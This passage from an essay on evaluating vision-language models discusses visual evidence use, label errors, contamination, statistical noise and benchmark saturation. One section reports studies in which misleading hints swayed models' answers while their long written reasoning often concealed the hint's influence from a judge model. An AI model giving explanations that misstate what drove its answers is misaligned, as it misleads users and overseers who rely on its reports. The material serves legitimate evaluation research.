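To measure use, they took pairs of images that differ in the relevant evidence, such as a photograph and a copy with one object removed. They kept the pairs where the model's own boxes differed and checked whether its answers differed too:

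$$\text{USE} = P(\text{answers differ} \mid \text{boxes differ})$$

This requires no answer key, and the question's wording cannot explain a change because it is the same for both images. NaturalBench has no object boxes, so the researchers instead compared the model's answers based on its own descriptions of the two images. The mathematics datasets have no image pairs, so for them USE is the model's accuracy from the image on problems it can solve from its own description.

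| Dataset | Subject | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF (subset) | Whether an object is present | 92.2% | 78.0% |
| NaturalBench | Pairs of photographs with opposite answers | 85.0% | 67.8% |
| MathVerse | Geometry | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| DynaMath | Mathematics | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| VLMs-are-Biased | Counting in images that contradict expectations | 10.9% | 24.6% |

The sixth dataset, V*, asks about small objects in large photographs and has no image pairs.

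VLMs-are-Biased includes a picture of a pig edited to have an extra leg. Qwen3-VL-8B drew boxes that matched the edit but answered that the pig had four legs. Across the dataset, 26.5% of its answers were wrong even though it had drawn the right number of boxes. Perception errors were much more common, occurring in 69.3% of its answers and 88.6% of InternVL's.

Hiding the image would not have revealed this problem, because seeing the image prompted Qwen to recall the familiar count. When Ding and colleagues substituted a plain grey image, 94.6% of Qwen's answers on VLMs-are-Biased changed, which suggests that the model relies heavily on the image. But it gave the familiar count for 75.9% of the edited images when it could see them and 16.6% when it could not. A low text-only baseline, such as MMBench's, therefore doesn't rule out answers from memory, because recognising the object may trigger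 the memory.

Giving the models the boxes they had drawn before asking the question raised USE on VLMs-are-Biased to about 61% for Qwen and 62% for InternVL. With more detailed images, Qwen's accuracy on the edited pictures rose from 8.1% to 29.8%. However, errors in the boxes can carry over to the answers. On BEAF images where Qwen had drawn a box for a removed object, its accuracy fell from 46.7% to zero.

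Ding and colleagues call a correct answer "genuine" only if the model's boxes are also correct, which is too strict for a model that draws poor boxes. On V*, InternVL answered 52.9% of questions correctly but got both the answer and the box right on only 0.5%. Without the image, it answered 35.1% correctly, so the image clearly helped with many of the answers that they class as correct without seeing the image.

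The six datasets do not include any of the five benchmarks, but researchers could edit the benchmarks' images in the same way. They could change the ZIP code on a DocVQA letter and check whether the model's answer also changes. In M3CoT's tower item, they could remove the clock and the wind vane one at a time to see whether a model relies on both.

### Several right answers and a single reply

*Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 457 questions about images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A typical question was "What color is the car?" for a photograph showing several cars of different colours. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave a single answer at least 95.8% of the time. When the prompt told them to list the candidates first, the rate of single answers ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 85% for Mistral Small 3.2.

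Dai and colleagues then marked the candidates on the image and told the models to inspect them, judge whether only one fitted, and then decide. This reduced the rate to 12% or less for every model. Marking the candidates made them easier to see, but without the instructions it barely helped four of the five models.

These results show that models can list evidence and then give an answer that does not take it into account. They may also reflect a convention, since someone who asks for the colour of "the car" usually expects one colour. All five benchmarks ask for one answer per item, so committing to one does not lower a model's score, and the scores would not reveal this behaviour.

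### Whether the written steps determine the answer

A direct way to test written reasoning is to cut it short and see whether the answer changes. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 VLMs in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, on test data that included 2,017 ScienceQA items with images. Most models were already accurate on ScienceQA after the first few steps, and the remaining steps changed their accuracy little. Reasoning models did improve steadily on MathVerse as they used more of their reasoning.

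Current models therefore don't seem to need most of the reasoning they write to get their ScienceQA scores, although they may still reason internally before writing anything.

The same researchers tested faithfulness on MathVerse by adding misleading hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular wrong option. They used only problems that the model usually solved without a hint, in versions where the image contained everything needed. Most kinds of hint still shifted the models' answers towards the wrong option.

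A second model then read the written reasoning and judged what had influenced the answer. Reasoning models mentioned the hints more often than ordinary models. But when the judge model had no information about the hint, the reasoning models' long explanations often looked like genuine reasoning about the image. The shorter explanations of ordinary models were easier to identify as unfaithful because they contradicted the image more visibly. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues did not run the hint test on ScienceQA, so they report no rate of unfaithful reasoning for that benchmark.

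Some models insert visual material, such as parts of the image, into their reasoning. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered the visual and written parts of this reasoning separately to see how much the answer changed, and concluded that the visual part was often unfaithful. They blame training that rewards a model for including visual material without checking whether it is correct.

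In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite the reasoning steps that misdescribed the image. This reduced the share of such steps while preserving the accuracy of the final answers. If correcting the descriptions had little effect on the answers, many of the faulty steps probably had not determined them.

### Evidence for right answers on the five benchmarks

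*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can point to the evidence for their answers, using 467 questions from DocVQA. Models had to give an answer and draw a box around the part of the page that supports it. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 72.9% of questions correctly but got both the answer and the box right on only 29.3% of questions, so about 60% of its correct answers came without the right box.

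A program chose the reference boxes by covering each part of the page in turn and selecting the part whose covering most reduced a model's confidence in the answer. It discarded unclear cases, and in a sample from DocVQA, the remaining boxes matched human choices 98.9% of the time. Poor labels are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap.

A better explanation is that the models are bad at drawing boxes. InternVL2.5-8B answered 59.0% of the questions correctly without drawing a single correct box, and it can hardly have guessed all those names and numbers. When De Grandis and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on their data, its box score rose from 14.6% to 75.3%, but its answer accuracy fell from 67.7% to 61.9%. Pointing to evidence and answering from it are evidently separate skills, so a wrong box is weak evidence of wrong reasoning.

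*DRAGON* (Kaniyar Narayana Iyengar, Ravi Kumar et al., 2026) ran a similar test that includes InfographicVQA, but gave the models the correct answer and asked them only to draw boxes around the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6's boxes had an average overlap score of 4.1% to 4.5% with the human-verified ones, depending on the prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro's reached at most 7.3%. The measure heavily penalizes small placement errors on small text, since a box drawn one line too low may not overlap at all. Because the models did not have to find the answer, the test also cannot show how often they answer correctly from the wrong evidence.

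For ScienceQA, the closest measurement is Huang and colleagues' test, which adds two questions to each item. It shows that models gave many right answers without all the necessary perception and knowledge, but it does not grade their written reasoning. No 2025 or 2026 count of right answers with wrong reasoning turned up for M3CoT or MMBench. That gap matters most for M3CoT, which was designed to require several correct steps.

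### When a right answer is enough

Someone who uses a VLM to copy totals from invoices mainly needs the totals to be right. A faulty explanation does no harm if nobody relies on it, and grading every step would add work and new errors. A box around the source of the total on the invoice can still be useful because a person can check the number, even if the box doesn't show how the model found it.

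The reasoning matters more when someone uses a score to predict how a model will do on different questions. A model that answers from memory will give the right number of legs for almost every photograph of a pig, but it will be wrong when the pig has an extra leg. To find such failures, a benchmark needs items on which the shortcut and sound reasoning lead to different answers. Scoring these items requires no judge, because the final answer is enough to distinguish the shortcut from sound reasoning.

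## What published scores show about noise, label errors, leakage and ceilings

Laboratories choose their own prompts, scorers and samples of questions, so a gap between two published scores can have several causes at once. Chance, wrong reference answers and test questions in the training data can also contribute. Researchers have published enough detail about the five benchmarks to estimate the size of some of these effects.

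### The standard error of a score

If a benchmark's creators had picked other questions of the same kind, the same model would have scored slightly differently. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 95% accuracy on DocVQA's 5,188 test questions, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{5{,}188}} \approx 0.003,$$

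or 0.3 percentage points. GPT-4V's 62.60% on M3CoT, with about 2,360 test questions, has a standard error of 1.0 points. A score usually lies within two standard errors of the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of such questions. That means within about 0.6 points on DocVQA and 2 points on M3CoT.

The formula assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. Partial credit reduces the spread of marks across questions, so the formula gives an upper limit when an average ANLS replaces $p$.

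The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which makes the standard error too small. DocVQA has about four questions per page, and one hard-to-read page can cause several errors. LandingAI, which sells document-reading software, lists 45 errors its system made on the validation split in *DocVQA Challenge*. Three of them come from a single page of weights and pulse rates. If the results for two questions on the same page had a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error would be about a quarter larger than the formula gives.

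### Small groups of questions in M3CoT

Scores for parts of a benchmark are much noisier than the total. Chen and colleagues report nine subject scores for each model on M3CoT. Every model's score for "theory" (number theory) is a multiple of 1/21, such as 4.76%, 9.52% or 19.05%, so the group evidently has only 21 questions. The same method gives the sizes of the other groups, and the table shows five of them with GPT-4V's scores.

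| Group | Questions | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Change in questions | Standard error of direct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 21 | 42.86% | 38.10% | −1 | 10.8 points |
| Geometry | 80 | 43.75% | 50.00% | +5 | 5.5 points |
| Physical commonsense | 90 | 87.78% | 83.33% | −4 | 3.5 points |
| Temporal commonsense | 123 | 82.11% | 82.93% | +1 | 3.5 points |
| Natural science | 783 | 54.66% | 63.09% | +66 | 1.8 points |

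With chain-of-thought, GPT-4V answers one fewer number theory question correctly and five more geometry questions. The percentages alone might suggest that chain-of-thought hurts it at number theory and helps it at geometry, but only the natural science gain is large enough to interpret on its own. GPT-4V's direct score in number theory differs from the human score of 76.19% by only seven questions.

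### Two prompts on the same questions

GPT-4V's direct and chain-of-thought totals come from the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises both scores and leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. The standard error of that difference would be about 1.4 points if each prompt had its own random set of questions, but comparing the two prompts requires a calculation that accounts for the shared questions.

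A paired test uses this by ignoring every question on which the two prompts had the same result. In McNemar's test, $b$ is the number of questions that changed from wrong to right and $c$ is the number that changed from right to wrong:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If neither prompt is really better, $z$ will rarely be above 2 or below −2. Readers usually can't calculate $z$ from a published table, because two accuracy figures give $b-c$ but not $b+c$. However, they can sometimes find its limits. GPT-4V answered 131 more questions correctly with chain-of-thought. Given its two scores, at most 1,865 answers can have changed between right and wrong, so $z$ is at least 3.0 and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

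Smaller gaps are much harder to interpret. In *MIRL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. The model scored 63.48% on M3CoT before training, 75.14% after training with an existing method and 74.35% after training with their new method, which needs fewer complete samples. The two trained versions are about 19 questions apart on the full test split. That gap would be convincing only if there were fewer than about 94 questions, or 4% of the split, that one version got right and the other got wrong. Two separately trained models that each miss a quarter of the questions probably differ on more than that, so their scores are best treated as a tie.

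*From Stages to States* reports a gap of only about four questions between two methods on M3CoT, which is too small for any paired test to make convincing. Even if one method got four questions right that the other missed, and the reverse never happened, chance alone would make all four favor the same method one time in eight.

A paired test also accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Researchers comparing training methods need to repeat the training, because a different random seed can change the model's score.

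### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

All the benchmark teams tried to remove faulty questions. Lu and colleagues checked ScienceQA by hand and deleted duplicates, questions with faulty data and questions with only one option. Where several answers were correct, they kept only one, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they also removed the others from the options. If they didn't, a model can choose a correct option and be marked wrong.

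For InfographicVQA, Mathew and colleagues let the second worker flag a question as unanswerable. For DocVQA, they reviewed only mismatched answers, so if both workers misread a smudged digit the same way, the error stayed in the dataset.

*DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, gives figures for errors that remain in three of the benchmarks. The researchers ran 27 VLMs with up to about 10 billion parameters and selected the questions that all of them got wrong. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each question was valid, based on the image, question and reference answer.

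| Benchmark | Questions | All 27 models wrong | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 5,349 | 6 | 2 (0.04%) |
| InfographicVQA | 2,801 | 37 | 12 (0.4%) |
| MMBench | 4,329 | 152 | 107 (2.5%) |

The MMBench total is larger than the 3,217 items in the whole revised benchmark, so it probably counts rotated copies of the same item or comes from an earlier version. The number of distinct faulty items may be well below 107. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 to mark a question as invalid when in doubt, so some rejected questions may be sound.

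The first step has the opposite effect and probably matters more. A question with a wrong reference answer escapes inspection if even one of the 27 models matches that answer. If all 27 guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would match it 99.96% of the time. Real models tend to agree on the right answer, so all 27 do fail some of the questions with wrong references, but many others must go unnoticed.

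The share of faulty items among those that every model fails can't simply be applied to the rest of a benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of label errors in vision benchmarks, reports that selecting items that models fail raises the proportion of wrong labels.

Checking only the items that every model gets wrong can miss many defects. Yuan and colleagues found that all 12 of the models they tried failed 695 of their 23,250 items, and that 27.8% of these, or about 193, were defective. They then widened the search to include, for example, items on which most models agreed on an answer other than the reference. Five models judged the suspicious items, and people checked those the models rejected. This confirmed 1,569 defects, about eight times as many. The total includes questions that the scorer could not mark reliably, as well as wrong or ambiguous ones.

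DocVQA shows a similar difference. DatBench found two faults in its 5,349 validation questions, while LandingAI disputes 18 of the reference answers to the same questions. LandingAI left these 18 questions out of its own score, so it had an interest in blaming the benchmark, but it published each one so that readers can check.

Some of the complaints are convincing. For one question, the reference answer gives a study number as "T0X 068ArB", with a zero in place of the letter O, while the system read "TOX 068 A+B". Another asks which day a calendar marks as a holiday, and both the reference answer, "Mon", and the system's answer, "25", could be right.

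Other cases look more like mistakes by the system. It read an addressee's name as "Dr. Darley" in one document and "Dr. Warley" in another, but the reference answer for both is "Dr. Darby". Another letter in the same collection is addressed to a William J. Darby, so the reference answers are probably correct. For two questions about an airline ticket, the system reported that it could not find the answer, which is not evidence that the reference answers are wrong.

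The opposite also happens, as in one of the 45 failures that LandingAI accepts as its own. The question asks where a presentation will take place. The system answered "Lexington, KY", but the reference answer is the name of a conference. The count of 18 is therefore rough, and it covers only questions that the system failed. LandingAI had no reason to examine a wrong reference answer that the system had matched.

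I found no comparable audit of ScienceQA or M3CoT. Knowing M3CoT's error rate would be especially useful because language models wrote parts of its mathematics and commonsense questions.

### How label errors limit the score

A model that answers every question correctly still loses credit where the reference is wrong. If a share $e$ of the references are wrong and a correct answer earns an average credit of $c$ on those questions, the model's score is

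$$S = 1 - e(1-c)$$

On a multiple-choice benchmark, $c$ is zero. If 2.5% of MMBench's reference answers were wrong, a perfect model would score 97.5%, and a model could score higher only by repeating some of the mistakes. With 18 wrong reference answers out of 5,349, the limit on DocVQA would be 99.66% under exact matching.

ANLS raises that limit because it gives partial credit for near matches, and many wrong references are close to the right answer. In one disputed case, the reference contract number ends in 1024 and the system's answer ends in 1020. If the system is right, it still scores 0.94 out of 1, since only one of 17 characters differs. It would get the same score if the reference were right and the system had misread the digit.

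*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a long-document benchmark, warns that a limit on scores caused by faulty items can't be distinguished from a limit on the models' abilities by looking at scores alone. If the best models all stop improving at 97%, the remaining 3% may be very hard questions or faulty ones, and the only way to find out is to inspect them.

A model can score above the human result on DocVQA, so that result is not a limit, though readers sometimes treat it as one. The volunteers' 0.981 ANLS reflects their own slips and differences in wording. A model can do better by learning the annotators' habits, such as whether to include a currency sign or the brackets around a phrase. It can learn these from the training split, which has about 39,500 questions.

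The human score also has a standard error of up to 0.2 points. A model that scores 0.985 ANLS therefore matches the references about as well as the volunteers did, or slightly better, but this doesn't show that it reads documents better than people do.

### Test questions in training data

Training on a benchmark's training split is legitimate, and Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) note in *Both Text and Images Leaked!* that the developers of several open VLMs have done so. However, the resulting scores aren't comparable with those of a model that has never seen the benchmark's style of question.

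Contamination, the presence of test items or near copies in the training data, can happen more easily with some benchmarks than with others. Anyone can obtain ScienceQA's test answers. M3CoT's *Leaderboard* invites researchers to email their scores or post them on GitHub, so they must be able to mark their own outputs. The test answers for MMBench, DocVQA and InfographicVQA are private, and the organisers score submissions themselves.

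Keeping test answers private doesn't fully prevent leaks. In the Hugging Face post *DocVQA Test Set Data Validation Inquiry*, Ryoo72 asked why someone's public copy of the DocVQA test set included answers when the organisers had never released any. The answers may have come from a model, in which case some are probably wrong. Developers gathering training data from the web could still collect them along with the test questions.

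Song and colleagues measured how much contamination can raise a score. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B several times, adding ScienceQA items to its usual training data, and tested each version on 1,340 ScienceQA test items. They then repeated the test with the answer options reordered.

| Items added to the training data | Original order | Shuffled options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| 2,000 items from the training split | 64.3% | 63.8% |
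| The 1,340 test items, early in training | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| The 1,340 test items, midway | 69.4% | 67.3% |
| The 1,340 test items, late in training | 70.2% | 66.9% |

Training on the test items raised the score by 9.0 points on average. The contaminated models still missed about 30% of the questions whose answers they had seen, so a score far below 100% doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. Shuffling the options removed only about a third of the gain, so MMBench's CircularEval, which rotates the options, would probably also leave much of it.

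The researchers used the drop in accuracy after shuffling the options as a sign of contamination in other models, because they assumed that a model that has memorised an item also remembers the order of its options. They count a drop of as little as 0.2 points as "minor" contamination, which is too low a threshold. On 2,000 items from ScienceQA's training split, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by 1.1 points, which they classify as minor. But about 254 of its answers (12.7%) changed from right to wrong and about 232 changed from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives a $z$ of about −1.0, so the drop is well within the range of chance.

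The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is stronger. Its score fell by 5.3 points on the training items, or 106 fewer correct answers, and $z$ would be below −2 even if all 2,000 results had changed. Its score fell by 2.4 points on the test items. Lu and colleagues took ScienceQA's questions from IXL Learning, an educational website, but shuffled the answer options. A model that remembers ScienceQA's option order has therefore probably seen a copy of the benchmark, not just the website.

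*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) deliberately contaminated open VLMs and reports that earlier detection methods missed the contamination or gave inconsistent results. A clean result from one of those methods is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw the test. The paper's own method changes the meaning of test items and checks how well a model's performance carries over to the new versions.

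Contamination can also come from images alone. *FineVision* (2025), which presents an open collection of training data, found that 1.02% of its images also appear in common benchmarks, compared with 2.15% to 3.05% in other open collections. These percentages are shares of the training data, so even a small one can represent many images. In a collection of a million images, 2% would be 20,000, more than the number of pages in DocVQA.

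When the researchers removed the overlapping images and retrained, average scores fell by 1.6 points with FineVision and by about 2.7 to 3.7 points with the other collections. These averages cover 11 benchmarks, so they don't show the effect on any single benchmark.

Nobody outside the company can run such a check on most commercial models. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, place MMBench among the benchmarks that rely on looking for contamination afterwards, because current models train on vast, undisclosed collections of web data.

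### Different test sets under the same name

The size of M3CoT's test set is unclear. The leaderboard gives 2,359 questions, but the subject scores in Chen and colleagues' paper fit a total of only 2,318. GPT-4V's score of 62.60% corresponds to 1,451 right answers out of 2,318. On all 2,359 questions, its score could range from 61.5% to 63.2%, depending on how it did on the other 41.

The paper's two human scores, 91.17% and 91.61%, differ by about ten questions. The leaderboard can't be used to settle such problems. Its maintainers collect scores by hand from papers and warn that there may be errors, missing data and figures they have misinterpreted. It is safer to check a score in the original paper before relying on it.

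Some researchers also report results on a sample of a benchmark under the benchmark's full name. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), a study of protecting data from unauthorised training, takes 1,000 examples each from ScienceQA and DocVQA and keeps 200 of each for testing. At 80% accuracy, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points. *AIM-CoT* (Li and Ma, 2025) uses 500 items each from M3CoT and ScienceQA for part of its analysis. Such samples can detect large effects within one study, but the scores shouldn't be listed beside results from the full test.

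Two laboratories' ScienceQA scores for the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, differ by 8.4 points. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reports 68.7% on items with images, while Song and colleagues report 60.3% on their 1,340 test items. The standard errors are about 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain the gap, and the prompts or the answer extraction probably differed. The gap is almost as large as the gain from training on the test items, so an unexpectedly high score from another laboratory is poor evidence of contamination unless both laboratories used the same setup.

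Companies' comparisons can combine several of these problems. LandingAI's *Answer 99.16% of DocVQA Without Images in QA* compares the company's 99.16% with 97.25% for the open model Qwen2-VL and an "estimated" human baseline of about 96% to 98%. LandingAI's figure is the share of validation questions it counted as correct after excluding the 18 disputed ones. The published human results are 94.36% exact matches and 0.981 ANLS, both on the test split.

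If the 18 excluded questions count as errors, LandingAI's system answered 5,286 of 5,349 correctly, or 98.82%. The company raised its score on these validation questions from 95.36% by improving the prompt and changing the format of the extracted text, so some of the improvement may be specific to them. A result from the test split, which LandingAI planned to publish later, would be better evidence.

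### Comparing models near the top of the scale

Scores on ScienceQA and DocVQA have little room to improve. A system scored 96.2% on ScienceQA as early as 2023, and LandingAI's DocVQA result is close to 99% however the disputed questions are counted. M3CoT scores have more room to improve, though a small trained model has reached 84.99%, far above GPT-4V's 62.60%. We found no top score from late 2026 for MMBench or InfographicVQA.

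DatBench's results indirectly suggest that InfographicVQA and MMBench contain few valid questions that only a much stronger model could answer. Only 37 of InfographicVQA's 2,801 validation questions (1.3%) were missed by all 27 small models. On MMBench, the share was 3.5%, and GPT-5.2 judged 70% of those items to be faulty. These figures don't mean that any single model is close to 100%, because with 27 models some of the correct answers must be lucky, especially on multiple-choice items.

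As scores approach 100%, label errors account for a growing share of a model's mistakes. Suppose that 18 of DocVQA's 5,349 validation references are wrong. A model with 80% accuracy makes about 1,070 errors, and the wrong references explain less than 2% of them. LandingAI's system failed 63 questions, and the 18 disputed ones are 29% of those. A team trying to fix the remaining errors at that level may spend much of its time training its system to reproduce annotators' mistakes.

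Real differences between models also become harder to detect. Suppose two models each score 98% on DocVQA's test split, so each makes about 104 errors, and half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong. The models then differ on about 104 questions. One model would need to lead by about 20 questions, or 0.4 points, for a paired test to give a convincing result, and neighbouring models on leaderboards are often closer than that.

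The overall ranking can still be broadly right. Yuan and colleagues removed faulty items, items that models could answer without the image, and items with average accuracy above 90%, which left less than a third of their original pool. The ranking of 27 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new orders. But those models ranged from small open ones to the largest commercial ones, and DatBench points out that almost any set of questions can put such different models in roughly the right order. The high correlation is therefore little evidence that a benchmark can correctly order two models that score 97% and 98%.

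Yuan and colleagues report that the spread of the models' scores relative to their average was 78% larger on the remaining items. Part of this increase is automatic, because removing easy questions lowers the average. The best of the 27 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 66.8% on the filtered set.

Harder images can have the same effect as harder questions. *DocIntent* tests models on questions from WildDocVQA about photographed document pages with blur, shadows, creases and similar problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.8 ANLS out of 100, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B 82.5, GPT-5.2 66.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 63.4. Some of the gap between models may come from wordy answers, which ANLS penalises. Even so, the results suggest that a model with high scores on clean scans may not be able to read a page photographed with a phone.

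Researchers still use the five benchmarks. DatBench, from January 2026, includes filtered versions of DocVQA, InfographicVQA and MMBench but omits ScienceQA and M3CoT. M3CoT remains common in papers on training and prompting methods, such as *MIRL* and *AIM-CoT*. Yuan and colleagues, however, used none of the five and drew on 18 other benchmarks.

Developers can still use a nearly saturated benchmark to detect when a change has made a model worse. If a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run and its DocVQA score falls from 97% to 90%, the drop is more than ten times the standard error. The developer can be confident that the model has become worse at answering the questions or at giving its answers in the format the scorer expects.
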